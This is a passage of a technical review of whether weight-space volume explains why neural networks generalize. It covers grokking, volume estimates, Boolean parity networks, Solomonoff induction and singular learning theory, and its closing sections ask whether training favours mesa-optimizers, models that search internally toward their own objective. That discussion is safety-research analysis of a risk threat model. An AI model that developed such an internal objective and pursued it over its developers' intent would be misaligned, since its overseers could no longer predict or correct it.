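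The third rule, x³ + xy² + y, limits the result. A one-line program can compute it, but AdamW never learned it, and typical networks that fit half of its table did not generalize either. Some reached a test accuracy of about 20%, well above chance but far from a general solution. Memorizing solutions can therefore occupy more volume than general ones even when the rule has a short description.

### Why training takes so long

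If general solutions occupy more volume, something must delay training. One possibility is an entropy barrier, in which networks of intermediate accuracy occupy less volume than memorizing ones, so a network moving at random would seldom cross it. The group found no such dip in volume. Typical test accuracy also changed smoothly as the training loss fell, whereas an earlier theory had compared grokking to an abrupt change of state such as freezing.

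They compare memorization to glass instead. A liquid that cools too fast solidifies before its atoms can form a crystal, and the atoms then rearrange very slowly. Similarly, AdamW reduces the training loss so fast that the network stops at a memorizing solution, where the gradients are too small to move it quickly. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes the same puzzle, in which the general solutions are accessible and statistically favored, yet AdamW spends a long time among the memorizing ones. At least for this task, volume is a poor predictor of which kind of solution the network has reached at a given point in training.

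The absence of a barrier may not carry over to other networks. *Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* reports experiments on linear networks with a penalty on large weights. Networks deliberately trapped in a low-accuracy state escaped only when SGD noise drove them over an energy barrier. A map with two coordinates can also hide barriers, because it groups all networks with the same loss and accuracy, even if they are far apart in weight space.

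### What happens without weight decay

The AdamW runs that showed grokking all used weight decay, so weight decay, rather than volume, may explain the grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, 2025) attributes the late improvement to weight decay slowly shrinking the weights after the network has fit the data, and reports support from several synthetic regression tasks. On this view, the network moves to the general solution because that solution has smaller weights, regardless of its volume.

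In one of the entropy experiments' two tests without weight decay, the group rescaled the weights after every step to keep their norm, or overall size, at 30. Grokking nearly disappeared, and AdamW's path ran only slightly below the typical accuracy for its loss. The map no longer reached the worst memorizing solutions. The results were similar for three widths and did not clearly show the larger advantage in narrow networks that the same researchers had found on other tasks. But fixing the norm also restricts the weights, so this test replaces weight decay with another form of regularization.

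The other test used WanD, an experimental optimizer that the group built from the Wang-Landau method. It records the training losses it has visited and adds random noise, which makes it less likely to settle in the first solution it finds. It has no weight decay and no limit on the weight norm. On modular addition, the network generalized after about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as with AdamW, but with almost no delay after fitting the training data. The weight norm grew to about 175 along the way, so a network can reach the general solution without shrinking its weights.

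WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near generalization. To stabilize it, the group blended it with AdamW in some later runs. On x² + y, the blend generalized nearly three times as fast as AdamW alone, but its proportions depended on test accuracy, which is not normally available during training.

Every AdamW run in these experiments used weight decay or a fixed norm. WanD's noise is meant to steer it toward large volumes, so its success supports the claim that general solutions are abundant but does not show that ordinary training would find them unaided, though the paper cites earlier work in which grokking occurred without regularization. The walls around the weights enclose the range that training on these tasks reaches, normally with weight decay. The proportions might be different in a much larger region.

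### The volume around one trained network

An entropy map adds up the volume of all networks with a given loss and accuracy. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead measure the region around a single trained network in which its behavior stays almost the same. A weight setting belongs to this region if, everywhere on the straight line between it and the trained network, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the trained network's output probabilities is less than 0.01. Scherlis and Belrose weight the region's volume by the distribution of initial weights, so it equals the probability that a randomly initialized network falls inside the region.

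The basic method is to start at the trained network, choose a random direction, and search for the distance r at which the behavior has changed too much. With n weights, the unweighted volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. This average is very hard to estimate because a few directions with unusually large r can contribute nearly all of the volume. In a network with a million weights, doubling r multiplies rⁿ by 2^1,000,000.

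Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10. But nearly every random direction has a component along the short axes, which limits the distance from the center to the boundary to about 1.4. A volume estimate based on such directions would be too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose conclude that the earlier method's estimates for real networks are usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude.

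The improved method samples long directions more often and then corrects for having done so. It finds these directions using the running average of squared gradients that Adam keeps for each weight, since a weight with small gradients can usually move further before the network's behavior changes. The estimate is still correct on average, and because it cannot be negative, it exceeds ten times the true value at most a tenth of the time. A larger estimate is therefore usually a better one, and the new method gave clearly larger estimates. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing an equivalent network at random is about one in 10^360,000,000.

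To compare good and bad generalization, Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR10. One version's loss included a term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of "poison" images. Both versions reached a low training loss, but the poisoned one generalized worse. Its region was also smaller, with or without the improved method. This was true even when they measured behavior only on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

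Until about 30,000 steps into training, however, the poisoned network had the larger region. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison term at first only slowed learning, and regions tend to shrink as a network learns. A large region can therefore mean that a network has learned little, so comparing regions is informative only when the networks fit the training data about equally well.

We don't know how far even the improved estimates are from the true volumes. Errors of millions of orders of magnitude need not invalidate a comparison if they affect both networks equally, but no independent measurement confirms that they do. The comparison also covers only individual regions, so poorly generalizing solutions could still fill most of the space if there were enough of them, even if each had a small region. Pakman and colleagues draw a related distinction between their version of the volume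 hypothesis, which concerns the total volume of networks that generalize, and Scherlis and Belrose's, which they describe as concerning the volume of regions with low training error.

Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They favor the weaker claim that volume governs which of several separate regions training reaches, but not exactly where it ends within that region. They also suggest that optimizers like Adam often generalize worse than SGD because their adjusted step sizes partly cancel the volume advantage of simple functions. This would fit the long time AdamW spends among memorizing solutions, but neither study tests it.

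### Short formulas in a discrete network

The effect of volume is easier to separate from what weight decay adds in a network where both can be counted. The discrete network that Mingard and colleagues introduced for Boolean functions comes close to this. Its hidden units are the "and" terms of a formula. A function's complexity K is the number of inputs mentioned in its shortest formula of this kind, counting repetitions, which equals the smallest number of nonzero incoming weights that can produce the function. A parity of k inputs has K = k × 2^(k−1).

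Mingard trained such networks with 128 hidden units on functions of seven inputs. Without weight decay, the training method samples networks that fit the data, roughly in proportion to volume. Weight decay adds a penalty on every nonzero weight.

For parity, we can calculate how small the prior probability is. A unit is compatible with a parity of k inputs if its term mentions all k inputs and requires an odd number of them to be 1. A random unit meets this condition with probability 2^(k−1)/3^k, and all 128 units must meet it. A unit whose weights are all zero is also compatible, but such units are too rare to matter much. The table gives the resulting upper bound on P(f) and the outcome of training.

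| Inputs in the parity | K | P(f) is at most about | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶¹ | eventually learned | learned perfectly from 64 examples |
| 4 | 32 | 10⁻¹²⁹ | 89% test accuracy in the run shown | 100% test accuracy in the run shown |
| 7 | 448 | 10⁻¹⁹⁶ | no better than chance | not learned |

Even copying a single input has a tiny prior probability, because the two constant functions together have at least 94% of the volume. With 64 units, which are enough to express every function of seven inputs, Mingard's approximation gives each constant function only about 3%. So extra width changes P(f) a great deal in this network, whereas Valle Pérez and colleagues expected it to have little effect in ordinary networks. The network can still learn to copy an input because the training data exclude the constant functions, and most of the other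 functions that fit the data have even less volume than copying does.

Mingard estimates that weight decay multiplies the posterior probability of each function by e^(−λK), where λ is the strength of the penalty. By this formula, the λ of 0.01 used in the experiments multiplies the odds of a function with K = 1 over one with K = 448 by about 87. The prior already favors the simpler of the two parities by around 135 orders of magnitude, so the penalty should add almost nothing.

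In practice, weight decay made a large difference. On the four-input parity, the network trained with weight decay found exactly the shortest formula, which has eight terms. Without weight decay, the number of nonzero weights stayed high and barely changed with the parity the network was learning.

Volume alone would not produce the compact version. A unit's seven incoming weights, each −1, 0 or 1, have 2,187 possible settings, of which 217 are compatible with the four-input parity. Only one of these, all zeros, switches the unit off. A random network that computes this parity therefore uses nearly all of its 128 units and has roughly 750 nonzero weights, although eight units and 32 weights would be enough. Volume favors functions with short formulas, but the typical network that computes such a function contains many redundant terms. This network's design exaggerates the effect because a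 unit can be switched off only by setting all its incoming weights to zero, whereas in an ordinary network setting a single outgoing weight to zero is enough.

By the same count, a unit with six nonzero weights is only about 6% less likely at λ = 0.01 than without the penalty, which is far too little to switch off 120 units. The effective penalty in the experiment was probably much stronger than the formula implies. The improvement from 89% to 100% is therefore evidence that weight decay can help, but it does not measure how much mild weight decay adds. Weight decay did not help at all on the seven-input parity, because even the shortest formula for parity is long.

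### Why the addition rule is not search

The evidence that volume alone can favor a general solution over a memorizing one comes mainly from an experiment on modular addition that restricts weights to a limited range and involves no search. The discrete-network experiment, which also involves no search, shows that the favored function need not have a compact form.

The addition rule turns two numbers into rotations, combines them and reads off the result. It takes the same few steps for every sum and does not try out alternatives. Although the last layer scores each of the 67 possible answers and the network outputs the highest-scoring one, a memorizing network does the same.

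One could solve modular addition by search, trying each z from 0 to 66 and checking whether x + y − z is divisible by 67. But the check requires adding the numbers and testing for a remainder, which are most of the steps in the direct rule, and the search also needs a way to go through the candidates. A preference for compact procedures would therefore count against search on this task. Search can be the shorter procedure when checking an answer is easier than producing one directly, as in finding a route through a maze. None of these experiments measured volumes on such a task.

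## Whether a prior over weights is a prior over short programs

The experiments described so far measured simplicity by compression, smoothness or formula length. A bolder claim is that volume in weight space tracks the length of computer programs. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq suggested that fitting a large network to data with SGD may be a rough version of Solomonoff induction that takes less compute. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that predicts by weighing all possible programs.

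### Predicting with every program

Ray Solomonoff proposed the method in 1964. It gives each program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing that program by feeding random bits to a universal (general-purpose) computer. To predict the next bit of a sequence, it keeps the programs whose output matches the sequence so far and averages their predictions in proportion to their weights. If only two programs remain, 100 and 110 bits long, and they disagree about the next bit, the shorter program's prediction gets a probability of 1024/1025. If that prediction is wrong, only the longer program remains.

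Suppose a program of K binary digits generates the sequence. Whenever the method gives the actual next digit a probability of one half or less, it then discards at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−K), because the method never discards the program that generates the sequence. This can therefore happen at most K times, however long the sequence is. But no computer can run the method exactly, because no procedure can identify all the programs that run forever without printing another digit.

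### Limits on length, time and memory

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, first derived the guarantee for a version that a computer could run in principle, and then replaced the programs with network weights. In the first version, each program receives an input and gives a probability for a yes-or-no label. All programs have T digits and the same prior probability, 2^(−T). Short programs still have an advantage, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' toy example, because a program that needs only C digits can end with any "garbage" digits, and its copies have a total prior probability of 2^(−C).

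The computer also stops each program after t steps and gives it only s cells of memory. The process that generates the labels may need more time or memory than this, so the guarantee compares the method with any program p that stays within the limits:

total error of the method ≤ C(p) + total error of p

The error on one example is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label, so guessing with probability 1/2 gives an error of 1 bit per label. If p needs 500 digits, the method's expected total error exceeds p's by at most 500 bits, for any number of examples. This bound is useful only if some fast program predicts well. Bushnaq points out that much of the real world can be predicted with practical amounts of computing, but has no firm explanation for why.

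Changing the computer has a limited effect on this guarantee, because the new computer can simulate the old one. The simulation adds the length of the simulator to C(p) and needs memory proportional to s and time proportional to t log t.

### The cost of a network in bits

For networks, Bushnaq draws D weights uniformly from a cube and updates on the data with Bayes' rule. Any setting w* in the cube can play the part of the program p. Because weights are real numbers, an exact match has zero volume, so Bushnaq allows a tolerance ε. A network matches w* if, for every possible input and both labels, the logarithms of their probabilities differ by at most ε. The cost of w* in bits is

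C(w*, ε) = −log₂(share of the cube that matches w*)

and after N examples the guarantee becomes

total error of the learner ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + total error of w*

The probability that the learner gives to the whole list of labels is an average of the probabilities given by all the networks in the cube. The matching networks have total weight 2^(−C) in this average, and each gives the list at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives it. The average is therefore at least 2^(−C−Nε) times the probability w* gives, and taking logarithms proves the bound.

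Suppose the matching networks fill 2^(−500) of the cube and ε is 0.001. Over 100,000 examples, the learner's total error exceeds that of w* by at most 600 bits, or 0.006 bits per label. Over 1,000 examples, the limit is 501 bits, about half the total error from guessing.

This guarantee, like the PAC-Bayes bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues, uses volume to bound error. It assumes nothing about simplicity and holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials.

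### Inputs unlike the training data

The PAC-Bayes bound requires training and test examples to come from the same source. Bushnaq's proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so it also covers a learner that sees photographs of animals outdoors and then indoors.

This generality requires the reference network w* itself to do well on the indoor photographs, and the matching networks to agree with it there too. That is stricter than agreeing on average over the training data, so it takes at least as many bits. To reduce the number of bits, Bushnaq suggests leaving out inputs the learner will never receive, such as images above a certain brightness.

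The bound also limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. Many networks that fit the outdoor photographs may disagree about indoor ones, so the learner could make most of its 600 bits of excess error on the first indoor photographs. It recovers because it keeps updating on the correct labels. A network whose weights stay fixed after training cannot update, so it could repeat the same mistake on every indoor photograph. The result therefore does not guarantee that a trained network will behave well in new situations.

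### The learning coefficient

A central question in singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, is how fast the number of bits needed grows as the tolerance shrinks. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with a mathematician who applies the theory to AI, introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep networks.

Let V(ε) be the share of weight space where the average loss is within ε of its minimum. For very small ε, and apart from logarithmic factors,

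V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Each halving of ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, or λ bits. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the weight must lie within √ε of zero, so λ is 1/2. With d such weights, λ is d/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, and a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near zero, gives λ = 1/4. Twice the learning coefficient therefore acts as an effective number of weights. In a network with a million weights and a λ of 1,000, each halving of ε shrinks the volume by 1,000 bits, compared with 500,000 if every weight added 1/2 to λ.

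λ matters when choosing ε, although Bushnaq's proof does not use it. Singular learning theory sets ε in proportion to 1/N, because Nε then stays constant while the volume term grows only as λ log₂ N. With a λ of 1,000, doubling the data from one million to two million examples adds about 1,000 bits to the total error. Bushnaq asks whether C(w*, ε) grows at a similar steady rate, and whether the sampling methods used to estimate λ could measure it, but leaves both questions open.

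λ measures how fast a region's volume shrinks, not the volume itself, so a region with a small λ can still be tiny if c is small. In comments on Bushnaq's earlier work, Murfet describes λ as measuring what it takes to refine weights that are already almost right, which leaves out what it takes to find them.

The formula may also apply only with unrealistic amounts of data. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 10⁻⁶w². Until ε falls to about 10⁻¹², the first term dominates and the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4. The volume shrinks at the rate given by the true value, 1/2, only after about a trillion examples. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in large networks the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of weights in the worst case. Its two worked cases, one of them modular addition, do not follow the theory's predictions at realistic scales.

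### Storing a program in the weights

The bound for networks becomes a statement about short programs only if short programs occupy large volumes of weight space. Dingle and colleagues' upper bound does not establish this, because it only prevents complex functions from having large volumes. A lower bound is also needed, to guarantee every short program a certain volume. Bushnaq conjectures that the negative base-2 logarithm of a program's volume is at most the program's length plus a fixed number of bits for simulating the computer that runs it.

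Bushnaq thinks the conjecture is false for arbitrary architectures, since a family of polynomials, for example, cannot simulate a computer. The best candidates for satisfying it are recurrent networks and transformers that feed their output back in as input. In the planned construction for a transformer, some layers act as a universal computer and others store the program, with one ReLU unit for each digit. A short program would leave most of the storage units unused, so their weights could vary freely.

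In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq explains where this fails. A strongly negative bias can keep an unused unit switched off, but the bias must stay negative and the incoming weights must be too small to overcome it, so the unit's weights are mostly but not completely free. If staying off required the bias to lie in the lower half of its range, a million unused units would add a million bits, far more than a 1,000-digit program. Bushnaq could not remove this overhead for transformers and had not tried recurrent networks.

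An earlier attempt gives an idea of its possible size. In the discussion of *Proof idea* (Bushnaq, 2025), each digit of the program takes f × (9/2 + 5d/2) bits, where f is the number of bits per weight and d is the width of the transformer's main data channel. With 16-bit weights and a width of 1,000, this comes to about 40,000 bits per digit. The figure is only a rough indication, because Bushnaq called the construction inefficient and, according to a later notice on *Proof idea*, the sketch contains many mistakes.

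With so much overhead, the guarantee does not determine which of two programs has more volume. On the universal computer, a program of 1,000 digits has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of one with 1,100. In the transformer, the shorter program would have a guaranteed volume of about 2^(−40,000,000). If the network could compute the longer program's function directly, without simulating a computer, and this took one million bits to specify, that function might have far more volume.

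Removing the factor of 40,000 would not fully solve the problem. Bushnaq also conjectures the reverse, that a program can imitate any network using the network's own bits plus a description of the architecture. If both conjectures held, the two priors would agree up to the fixed number of bits needed to translate between networks and programs. But if translation took 10,000 bits, it could still reverse the ranking of two programs whose lengths differ by 100 digits.

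Murfet raised a related objection to the earlier sketch. In Solomonoff induction, program length enters through the choice of prior. With continuous weights, the prior affects only a constant term in the error, while the term containing λ grows with the amount of data. Bushnaq replied that the architecture can turn a uniform prior over weights into a prior over programs, because unused storage leaves weights free. Murfet accepted that this could make program length an upper bound on λ, but noted that λ could be much lower.

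For networks that do not feed their output back in, Bushnaq expects the prior over weights to penalize the size of a circuit, which cannot reuse a step, rather than the length of a program. Kaarel Hänni points out a gap in this version too, in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes*. A uniform draw of programs favors short ones because they leave more garbage digits, which can take any value, but Hänni knows of no proof that a uniform draw of circuits up to a certain size similarly favors simple circuits.

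### Skalse's polynomial

Joar Skalse, a coauthor of the theorem on single threshold units, argued that singular learning theory does not explain generalization at all. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, gives the example of a model with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The only training example is f(1) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and Skalse considers the constant 1 the simplest, but the model favors x⁴. Getting x⁴ requires the last product to be close to zero and θ₁ to be close to 1, while getting the constant requires the reverse. A product of five numbers is close to zero much more often than a single number is. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, the last product is within 0.01 of zero in 51% of draws, and θ₁ in only 1%.

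All five functions have the same learning coefficient, λ = 5/2, because each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2. Skalse describes x⁴ as having the lowest, but it gets more volume only by logarithmic factors. The criticism does not depend on this detail, because the model meets the theory's assumptions and still gives more volume to a function that most people would consider a worse guess. Skalse concludes that the theory guarantees good predictions only relative to the model's own prior, and that someone still has to show that this prior suits real problems.

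In reply, Murfet separates two questions. The first is how any model with more weights than examples can generalize. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about infinite data and about the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Murfet agrees that the theory does not answer this, but says it reduces the question to why networks have a low λ on such data. Skalse accepts this as an accurate statement of the criticism, but thinks studying the parameter-function map directly is more promising.

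Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that λ already depends on the parameter-function map, and that the expected error of Bayesian learning after n examples is about λ/n when n is large. Both points are correct, but they do not answer Murfet's second question, because the theory takes the map as given, whether it belongs to a neural network or to Skalse's polynomial.

Skalse accepts that the polynomial is an artificial case, and thinks that a low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks. The proofs about redundant units support this, because a function that needs few units leaves many weights free to vary. But this argument relies on a fact about neural networks that does not follow from singular learning theory.

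### Very wide networks as polynomial fitting

Hänni argues that some neural networks also behave more like polynomials than like programs. If we write binary inputs as −1 and 1, every yes-or-no function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. For example, AND is (−1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/2. Hänni's calculation suggests that an infinitely wide network learns by fitting the coefficients of such a sum, with a penalty on each product that depends on how many inputs it contains. Hänni calls the calculation loose and possibly wrong. Symmetry supports it for fully connected networks, because the correlation between the outputs for two inputs depends only on the number of digits in which the inputs agree, so all products of the same number of inputs must get the same penalty.

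Suppose there are 20 inputs and the target is the product of five of them, which allows 15,504 possible products. A learner that considered only these products could find the right one from about 14 examples, because each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates. An infinitely wide network instead has to estimate a separate coefficient for each product, which generally takes thousands of examples. Hänni suspects that the difference arises because a program or a deep circuit can compute a useful intermediate result once and use it in later steps, while an infinitely wide network keeps its initial random features and cannot learn new ones.

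This is consistent with the evidence for simplicity bias in very wide networks. The infinitely wide network in the experiments by Mingard and colleagues classified handwritten digits accurately, and a preference for products of few inputs is a kind of simplicity bias. But having few inputs per product is different from having a short program, so evidence that relies on the infinite-width approximation gives little support to the comparison with Solomonoff induction. Networks of ordinary width can learn features, but it is unknown whether this brings them closer to a prior over programs.

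### Averaging over weights and searching among them

Bushnaq's bound concerns a Bayesian learner that averages over the entire cube of weights, while SGD follows a single path through it. Hänni thinks these are completely different learning methods in most cases, and doubts that SGD's success is good evidence about the Bayesian learner. Mingard and colleagues found a close match between the two on MNIST, which is evidence against a sharp separation, but the match was much weaker on CIFAR10.

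Bushnaq also mentions parity as a problem that Bayesian learning can solve and SGD cannot. If the target is the parity of an unknown subset of 20 inputs, there are about a million candidates, and 20 or so examples are usually enough to identify the right one. But a candidate that includes one wrong input is right only half the time, so SGD has almost no way to detect that a partly correct answer is close.

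Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, found a similar gap with a training objective that directly penalizes long descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favored a simple transformer that generalized well, but standard optimizers did not find it from a random start, so an explicit preference for short descriptions does not guarantee that training will find them.

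### What Solomonoff induction can justify

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) argues that a proof of a close match between a network's prior and Solomonoff's would explain less than it seems to. The guarantee behind Solomonoff induction holds for any weighted average of predictors. If a predictor has weight w, the average has at most log₂(1/w) bits more total error than that predictor, on any sequence. Bushnaq's bound has the same form, with volume as the weight. Because each predictor only needs some weight, one could give some long programs more weight than shorter ones and still have a guarantee, though with different constants. So the guarantee does not show that the predictions are good because of a preference for simplicity.

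Sterkenburg also questions whether a practical method can share the ideal method's strengths. Solomonoff induction eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly. No computable predictor can do this, because a program can run the predictor and always output a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor never learns it. This limitation applies to Bushnaq's version with limited time and memory, and to every real network.

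Calling a network an approximation of Solomonoff induction therefore means little by itself. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable predictor, one can design a universal computer and a set of limits under which that predictor counts as such an approximation. The choice of computer can also change the complexity of a particular sequence by any amount. This objection has less force against a bound like Bushnaq's, provided that the computer is fixed in advance and the translation overhead is stated in bits, but nobody has yet brought that overhead under control.

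Sterkenburg applies the criticism to Mingard, Rees and colleagues, who noted a qualitative similarity between their networks and Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the measured bias interesting and possibly significant, but sees little use in treating it as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. Like any other prior, the measured bias suits only some kinds of data, and researchers still have to find out which.

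## Whether volume alone favors search

If volume in weight space did track program length despite the translation overhead, it would tend to favor search on tasks where a search routine is shorter than the alternatives. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that many tasks are like this. They introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective.

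### The compression argument

Some tasks require a complicated policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation). Hubinger and colleagues reason that training favors simple models, so it will tend to find a compressed form of such a policy, such as search. A model that searches only has to store a way of finding the policy, rather than the policy itself.

One example is a single long maze. Listing every turn can take more bits than describing a routine that finds a path through any maze. If the path has 1,000 junctions with three exits each, the list takes about 1,585 bits, so a 1,000-bit path-finding routine would be shorter. With enough pressure toward short descriptions, training on one maze could therefore produce a model that solves every maze.

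This pressure toward simplicity can come from regularization, shared weights, or limited capacity. It can also come from the architecture's bias, and Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions even without regularization. In an overparameterized network without regularization, only the architecture's bias remains, including the effect of any shared weights.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that varied environments favor search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total. Building a search routine that contributes x bits in every situation uses up f(x) of them, and training has to divide the rest among N situations. Each situation therefore gets

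(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Suppose P is 10,000 and a routine that contributes 5 bits costs 4,000. With 100 situations, training without search gives each one 100 bits, while training with search gives 60 + 5 = 65. With 1,000 situations, the figures are 10 and 11. Search wins once there are more than 800 situations.

The group calls this a toy model. It assumes that each situation needs a completely different policy, which leaves out heuristics that work in many situations, such as "take an undefended piece" in chess. A collection of such heuristics is a stronger alternative to search than a table of stored answers.

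### A fixed amount of computation

In a 2022 essay, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov objected that short programs are the wrong model for what training finds. The shortest program for a problem is often a search, because nothing limits its running time. Bogosort, for example, is a very short but extremely slow program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. A network has fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov's illustration allows 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory. Search uses computation that could run a better policy, so Vendrov thinks the result may well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

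If a search needs 200 sequential steps and the network can perform only 50, no setting of the weights implements the search, so its volume is zero. But if the search fits within the network's computational budget, the amount of computation it uses matters less for volume, because the comparison includes only networks that already fit the data, and using idle units better would not improve that fit.

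Vendrov excludes control from the argument, as in a thermostat that compares the actual temperature with the desired one. Vendrov also allows that search might be favored in randomized mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to use.

One commenter replied that gradient descent does not need to select for short programs directly, because behaviors with short descriptions fill more of the parameter space. Training starts at a random point and selects by behavior, so it tends to find these behaviors. The commenter added that most short programs for a given behavior are not coherent optimizers. This defense of the volume argument therefore does not predict explicit search.

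Vendrov answered with a model that consists of a single square matrix of weights. Its behavior generally has no shorter description than the matrix itself. One might call non-invertible matrices simpler, but a random matrix is almost certain to be invertible, so the pressure toward simplicity is negligible. This refutes the claim that volume favors short descriptions in every model. But every setting of the matrix's weights gives a different function, so the model lacks the redundancy that gives simple functions their volume in larger networks. The random matrix also represents the model before training, and training data can rule out most of the complex functions.

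### How broad a notion of search

John Wentworth explicitly bases the compression argument on the volume that a procedure gains by leaving weights free. He thinks we can probably rule out a large collection of situation-specific rules, because it is much less compact than a search routine with a simple objective.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". Wentworth uses it for any method that can take a problem from a broad class and return a plan that solves it. Trying candidates one by one is the crudest such method. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses estimates of the remaining distance to avoid exploring most routes. Wentworth also argues that some heuristics are general-purpose, and that solving one problem involves solving many subproblems, so a network could reuse one compact routine.

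Vendrov objects that this definition would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations without considering alternatives. Under the broader definition, the compression argument is more plausible but predicts less. A general problem solver could consist largely of heuristics and stored solutions to common subproblems, which is close to what Vendrov expects. The narrower claim, that the network generates candidates and evaluates them, needs additional support.

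### The same outputs from different mechanisms

Measurements of P(f) cannot provide that support. On a fixed list of mazes,

P(f) = V_search + V_heuristics + V_table + V_other

where each V is the volume of the weight settings that compute f by that kind of procedure. If P(f) is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, nearly all of it could come from search, or none of it. Conditioning on the training data does not help, because it divides all four terms by the same P(S). Even a perfect match between SGD and the posterior over functions would leave the ratio of V_search to V_heuristics unknown.

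Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its input-output behavior. Testing a network on more mazes would not show whether it uses search, because a network can generalize perfectly without search, as in modular addition.

To measure the separate volumes, researchers would need to tell from a network's weights which procedure it uses, and do this for a large sample of networks that fit the data. They could not assume that the most compact procedure fills most of the volume, because in the discrete network that learned four-input parity, a typical solution used nearly all 128 units, although eight would have been enough.

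### An illustrative count in bits

The ranking could depend on the architecture, as an invented example shows. A network must choose the right one of four actions in each of 1,000 situations. A table of stored answers takes 2 bits per situation, or 2,000 bits in total.

A set of heuristics takes about 600 bits: 480 for rules that are right in 99% of situations, and about 12 for each of the ten exceptions (10 to identify the situation and 2 to give the action). A search repeats the same step ten times, and specifying that step takes 500 bits. The whole search therefore takes 500 bits if the network reuses the weights, or 5,000 if each of ten layers needs its own copy.

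The table also shows what happens with more situations, if the rules keep failing in 1% of them.

| Situations | Stored answers | One set of heuristics | Search, reused weights | Search, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 bits | 600 bits | 500 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 20,000 bits | about 2,000 bits | 500 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 200,000 bits | about 19,000 bits | 500 bits | 5,000 bits |

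A procedure that takes C bits to specify occupies a fraction 2^(−C) of the weight space. With 1,000 situations, search has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times the volume of the heuristics if it reuses its weights. If it needs ten copies of those weights, the heuristics have 2⁴⁴⁰⁰ times the volume of search, and even the table has 2³⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of search.

These ratios compare single procedures, but many sets of heuristics may give the same 1,000 answers. If there are 2¹⁵⁰ of them, each requiring 600 bits and occupying its own region of weight space, their total volume is 2⁻⁴⁵⁰. That is 2⁵⁰ times the volume of a single search routine, even in the network that reuses its weights. Search routines can vary too, for example in the order in which they consider candidates. With 2⁶⁰ versions at 500 bits each, search would again have the larger total volume. Whether volume favors search therefore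 depends on the total volumes of the two classes, not only on whether a short search routine exists.

With 100,000 situations, search takes fewer bits than a set of heuristics, even if every layer needs its own copy of the search. This is similar to Hubinger and colleagues' argument about variety, but it depends on how often the heuristics fail. If another 500 bits of rules removed nearly all the exceptions, the heuristics would take about 1,000 bits, which is fewer than the copied search would take.

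A layered network can also reuse its weights by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, because all its layers run again for each piece of text it writes. If reading and writing add 50 bits, the search needs 550 bits, which is fewer than the single set of heuristics needs at 1,000 situations. If they add 150 bits, the search needs 650, which is more than the heuristics need. The network must be able to write these steps before it answers, so the ranking can depend on how people use the network as well as on its architecture.

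Searching ten steps ahead may take fewer than ten layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer that performs depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up. With k layers, it can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 5 steps for five layers and 129 for ten. Looking ten steps ahead would take seven layers. At 500 bits per layer, that would be 3,500 bits, still far more than the heuristics need at 1,000 situations. The paper also shows that gradient-based training can find this construction from suitably chosen examples with written-out reasoning, but it does not measure the construction's volume in parameter space.

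### Does Neural Redshift count against mesa-optimizers?

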